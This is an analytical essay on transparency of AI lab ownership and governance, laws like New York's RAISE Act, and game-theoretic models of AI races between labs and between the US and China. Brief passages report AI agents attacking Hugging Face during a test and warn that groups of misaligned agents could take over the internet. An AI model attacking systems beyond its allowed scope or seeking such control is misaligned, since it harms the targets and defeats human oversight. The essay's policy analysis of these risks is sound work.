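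A revenue threshold makes sense for the expensive duties. Start-ups can't easily afford a staff to write risk frameworks, and revenue is easier for officials to check than computing power. But a list of a company's largest shareholders costs almost nothing to prepare, because every company that issues shares has to keep track of who holds them. New York could require this list from any frontier developer, or from any AI lab that had raised $1 billion, without burdening small companies.

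The amendment also removed a clause that treated a model made by distillation as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. That clause might have covered DeepSeek's V3 if DeepSeek had distilled it from American models, since the company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. V3 doesn't qualify under the final law because it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

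### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The December 2025 edition graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Many of the indicators had changed, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. The gap between IBM and xAI is better evidence that labs can disclose a great deal when they want to, although IBM has less to lose by disclosing because it isn't trying to build the most capable models.

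The index doesn't score companies on their shareholders, voting rights or funding. The closest indicators cover topics such as how the teams behind a model are organised and what the model cost. A lab could get full marks while hiding who controls it. The index grades a company's flagship model, so Safe Superintelligence, which hadn't released one, could not get a score.

### Proposals that go further

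*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs will increasingly keep their best systems to themselves and use them to build better ones. Laws triggered by a public release would then miss the systems that matter most. The paper proposes that labs describe an internal system's abilities and safeguards to selected parties, such as relevant government agencies, before using it. In return, governments could offer energy or help with security.

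They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover a company's internal use of its own AI. New York's final law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which rules out this reading. The law covers internal use separately, through quarterly risk summaries that only large developers have to send and that officials keep confidential.

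Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want to know who can stop a lab. They suggest that every lab answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can stop a project, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

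Under the proposal, an answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop a project that somebody has used or tested. A lab that has never stopped anything should say so. Each lab would also publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power to stop a project, who can override them and who must be told about the override. These would be the only requests at first. Later a contract, and eventually a law, would let an independent supervisor halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a set size. All the labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no lab could punish its own supervisor by cutting their pay.

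OpenAI could already answer part of the first question. Its safety committee has asked for delays, which the public knows only because the chairman had to testify in a lawsuit. A governance map would also have to show whether the committee could stop a military contract. For Anthropic, it would have to show whether the founders and employees can overrule the trust that appoints most of the directors.

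A map of formal powers would not show that an investor can end a project by refusing to pay for the next one. The paper partly addresses this because it extends the same three questions to investors. An Abu Dhabi fund, for example, could say whether its contract lets it block any of a lab's decisions. But the fund would have less reason than the lab to answer, and nobody has proposed a penalty for not answering.

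### Secrets, rivals and empty paperwork

Labs can reasonably object that some disclosures would expose trade secrets or make their models easier to steal. The American laws allow for this. A developer in New York may black out parts of a published document to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or its trade secrets. It has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

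The objection is much weaker for ownership, because nobody can copy a model from a list of shareholders. China's registry shows which partnerships invested in DeepSeek, and DeepSeek still had to turn investors away. Some investors have good reasons for privacy, such as not wanting one lab to know they are negotiating with another. New York could address that concern by letting officials see all holdings while keeping the smaller ones from the public.

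Naming the people who can stop a project carries a different risk, because someone who wants the project to continue could threaten or bribe them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of the person who made the decision but withhold from the public the names of staff who raise objections. That seems a fair compromise if the decision-maker is a senior executive, whose name and job are usually public anyway.

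They also argue that their plan gives rivals little help, because labs would reveal how they make decisions, not what their models can do. This is true of the governance map but less true of another part of the plan, in which labs publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A competitor could use several years of those figures to predict when the next model was coming. Rounding the figures to the nearest three months would hide much of the timing information and still show whether checking was falling behind development.

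The hardest problem is that a lab can formally comply without changing what it does. New York can fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to write a vague one. A committee that can stop a model may never do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss bank regulator FINMA, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

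They demand evidence that someone has used or tested the power under independent observation. A lab could still stage an easy test by delaying a minor model for a day. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after somebody objected, but the lab would do the counting until a supervisor is in place. Outside checks would help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help New York review the labs' frameworks.

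Regulators can check ownership more easily than good governance. A regulator may never be able to prove that a lab "takes safety seriously", but it can compare a list of shareholders with the company's share register and see whether any are missing. New York's office can fine a lab for submitting false information, but the Act doesn't require labs to hand over the register, which would give the office a better chance of finding such information.

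## How uncertainty about a rival's owners and aims affects a race

Rival labs and governments want to know who owns and funds a lab because the answer affects how fast they think they have to move. A lab may skip safety tests if it thinks a strong competitor is close behind, and it may skip more of them if it thinks that competitor's victory would be a disaster.

Two groups of researchers have modeled an AI race mathematically, and in both models better information about rivals can make the race either safer or more dangerous. What rivals know about each other's strength has a different effect from what they know about each other's aims. Aims matter most in the argument about China, because American officials and labs often justify speed by saying that China is racing to build general AI.

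### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

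Suppose a team with ability 0.8 chooses safety of 0.6, and a team with ability 0.5 chooses 0.1. Their scores (ability minus safety) are 0.2 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins the race, and there is a 90 percent chance of disaster.

The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, two teams' abilities differ by more than 3 on average, so skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on precautions.

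The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team would mind a rival's success. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

A rival's owners and aims mainly affect enmity, which is how much a lab would mind losing to that rival. A lab would probably mind more if it believed a hostile army controlled the rival than if the rival shared its aims. A rival's funding mainly affects its ability, because money buys chips and researchers. Ownership can also change the number of teams, since two labs that answer to the same owner may not really be competing.

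### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team could be unsure of its own ability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it may know exactly what staff and equipment it has without knowing how hard it is to build powerful AI.

Since the teams all know the same things, they choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

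1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that it was losing by less than ε.
2. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth s × (1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

Every team cuts its safety until the gain from cutting further equals the cost, which gives s = μ/(n × e), capped at 1.

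The table shows the results when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety | Chance of disaster, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 |

With two teams, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Enmity has this effect whether or not the rival deserves it. Two labs with similar aims would run that 50 percent risk if each wrongly believed that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

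Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the level of enmity, but one can extend their formula to labs that are unsure of each other's aims. Suppose two labs think enmity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. They will act on the average, 0.75, and the risk of disaster will be 33 percent. If both learned the true level first, the risk would be 0 or 50 percent, for an average of 25 percent, so learning about aims makes this race safer.

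Learning about rivals' aims can also make a race riskier. If enmity were equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, labs that didn't know which would act on the average of 0.5 and take no risk. If they learned the truth, half the time they would find that enmity was 0.75, and the average risk would rise to 17 percent. Information about aims is most useful when rivals already suspect the worst of each other.

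### When teams know their own or each other's abilities

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Weak teams take more risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With two teams and enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its ability, so a team with ability 1 chooses 0.5 and a team with ability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

In the third version, every team knows every team's ability. The winner's safety equals its lead over the next team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

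The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody's ability is known, percent | Each knows its own, percent | Everyone knows both, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rival's. In the first row, it is safer for teams to know both abilities than only their own, but the reverse is true when ability matters more.

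Whether teams know each other's abilities affects when they take big risks. When each team knows only its own ability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that two teams are both in the bottom tenth of the ability range is 1 percent. When abilities are public, even a strong leader will take big risks if its rival is close behind. The chance that two teams' abilities differ by less than a tenth of the range is 19 percent.

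### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. Its model of a race between two states includes a parameter called decisiveness, m, which determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning.

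Suppose two states are evenly matched and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if m is 1, to 73 percent if m is 10, and to more than 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams.

In this model, a race is still at least as safe when no one knows anyone's ability as when each competitor knows only its own. But making everyone's ability public is safer than keeping it private unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

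Luck makes cutting corners less useful to closely matched rivals. If giving up 0.1 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by only two percentage points, a public near-tie is no longer very dangerous. Private knowledge remains risky, because a weak state that might give up if it could see how far behind it is may still gamble when it can't, and with luck it may win.

The practical question is therefore how decisive the race to general AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving something that already exists. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That warning has held up poorly, because labs now use AI to do much of the work of building better AI. Stix and colleagues argue that this could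 produce a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading lab can pull further ahead. If so, small leads matter a great deal and publishing them is risky.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Cold War to support their case for disclosure. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The researchers suggest that credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented a dangerous race.

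The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew the Soviet Union was far behind. Such a discovery evidently doesn't always persuade a government to slow down. The example also differs from the model because Khrushchev's boast was false, and states in the model never lie.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. When neither state knows its own ability and enmity is 1, making the loser responsible for half the risk halves the level of safety each state chooses, if that level would otherwise be below the maximum. This version is closer to how AI labs work. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any lab had won the race.

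### Which disclosures make a race safer

In both models, lower enmity never increases the risk, which is a reason to want credible evidence that rivals have compatible aims. But a lab with terrible aims would also claim to have good ones. Information about who can stop a project or overrule a safety committee is more useful than a mission statement, because rivals can check some of it and it reveals little about what the lab can build.

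Working together may also lower enmity. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the earlier model in arguing that labs should test each other's systems, report accidents to each other and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. American competition law may discourage this, because regulators could treat an agreement to pause as an illegal restriction on output, and even a small chance of a lawsuit might deter a company. Felstead suggests that Congress or the regulators create exemptions for safety work.

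The case for publishing a lab's abilities is much weaker in these models. Publishing them would probably help if one lab were far ahead, or if luck mattered a lot. In a close and decisive race, it could persuade both leaders to cut corners. Sharing the details only with government agencies, as Stix and colleagues propose, would avoid some of this danger. This would work better between two American labs than between countries, because a foreign government may be helping one of the competitors.

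Outsiders can learn little about a lab's ability from a list of its shareholders, but more from its total funding. If they know how much DeepSeek raised, or how much cash Anthropic has, they can estimate how much computing each could afford. Listed companies must publish such figures to protect investors, regardless of how this affects the race.

Neither model is a good argument for secrecy as a general policy. Both leave out agreements, and an agreement to slow down is hard to enforce if nobody can see what the others are building. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. The models also take what each side knows as given, so they can't show what happens when labs bluff, spy or choose what to reveal.

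### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

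Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want training to stop. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Competition with China limits how far Amodei would go. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead over China, because falling behind would create its own dangers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, his plan includes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

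This argument closely resembles the version of the model in which everyone's ability is public. The leader has room to take precautions in proportion to its lead, but it takes fewer the more it fears its rival. Amodei fears China considerably. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, quotes the essay's descriptions of China as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

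How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how large the lead is and how quickly a slowdown would shrink it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its labs couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese labs copy American models' outputs, adopt methods that American labs have already tested, and pick up ideas from published research. If American labs held back each new model for six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

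That is a good reason to think the United States could delay releases without losing its lead, but delays wouldn't achieve what Amodei wants. ChinaTalk notes that they don't slow the growth of capabilities, since labs could keep building more powerful models in private. Delays would give a lab more time to test a model before release, but they wouldn't prevent an accident during the tests. Limiting computing power or the use of AI in research would slow development itself, and ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the U.S. lead but probably not erase it.

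Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is also optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American labs split the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The American advantage is therefore reassuring only if American labs could pool their computing power in an emergency, or if China couldn't.

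A larger lead might not make the race safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that the effect depends on hostility. It finds that a country that is behind and only moderately hostile won't use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high. If that is right, export controls could give the United States more time for safety while making a hostile China more willing to take risks.

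### Is China racing to build general AI?

A country or company is racing if it wants to reach a goal first and will give something up to do so. Much of the evidence about China shows only that people there want to build advanced AI.

The evidence of a race is strongest for the labs. Liang Wenfeng says that DeepSeek aims to build general AI, and Zhipu's lawyers say the same of Zhipu. But a lab that cared above all about finishing first would normally keep its best work to itself, and DeepSeek gives its models away. Giving them away is only weak evidence against a race while DeepSeek trails the leaders.

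People who believe the Chinese state is racing can point to its plans and actions. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. State investors put money into DeepSeek in 2026, and China forced Meta to give up Manus, which suggests that it considers AI companies too valuable to lose.

All of this also fits an ordinary industrial policy. Governments often want their country to lead in an important technology, and a country can lead in AI without being the first to build general AI. The state's stake in DeepSeek is small and carries almost no votes. In August 2025 the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan that concentrated on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. The government could pursue both widespread use and general AI, but the plan suggests that its public priority is widespread use.

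American labs' statements add less evidence than one might expect about whether China is racing. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. This may well be true, but it concerns what China could do with more chips rather than what it is trying to do. Anthropic also argues, in an essay on two possible futures for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules, which is a reason to want to win whether or not China is racing.

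Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, but it has also acted on its warnings at some cost. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions. Giving up paying customers is better evidence than testimony that Anthropic believes its warnings, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

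Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of an AI race with China may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities. It describes how American companies have used the idea to seek government contracts and lighter regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win the "AI War".

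These examples show that American companies profit from talk of a race, which is a reason to check their claims carefully. The examples don't show that the claims are false, and Transformer accepts that some people who make them are sincere.

People also disagree about what would happen if China took the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. A supporter of Amodei could answer that AI which improves itself might turn a small advantage into a huge one. Bauschard asks why, in that case, we should assume the United States would still control that AI.

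Some Chinese labs are probably trying to build general AI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build it first. That isn't very reassuring, because a secret programme would leave little public evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were both highly secret. A government can also change its aims faster than it can build data centres, so a cautious rival would prepare for more than China's current intentions.

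### Whether talk of a race can create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could help start one, even if nobody had been racing before. The Transformer article is also based partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

Their warning fits the models. If two countries begin with enmity of 0.5 and politicians convince each that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the danger rises even though neither country's abilities or plans have changed. Such beliefs also influenced the development of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

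Some critics think Amodei is making this mistake. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to one of his earlier essays, accuses him of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. It warns that emphasising hostility towards China could create the danger he wants to avoid. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view in Washington raises the risk of a conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan.

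China's response to Amodei's essay supports part of this criticism. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper might have said the same about a gentler essay, since Amodei also supports restricting the chips China can buy.

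Falcucci proposes that Amodei keep his policies but emphasize the Chinese threat less. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common danger, but concedes that it didn't examine political leaders. Leaders seem able to combine hostile language with negotiation. Kumari reports that Trump rejected calls to slow down in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. In 1987, after decades of much worse hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites.

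Race talk may make the race more dangerous, though it doesn't make cooperation impossible. American debates concentrate on how bad a Chinese victory would be, but Chinese labs and officials also have to judge how bad an American victory would be. The more they fear it, the less safety they are likely to accept. When American leaders promise to win an AI war, they give China a reason to cut corners on safety. They could reduce that fear without giving up their lead by saying how they would use it and letting China verify at least some of what they say.
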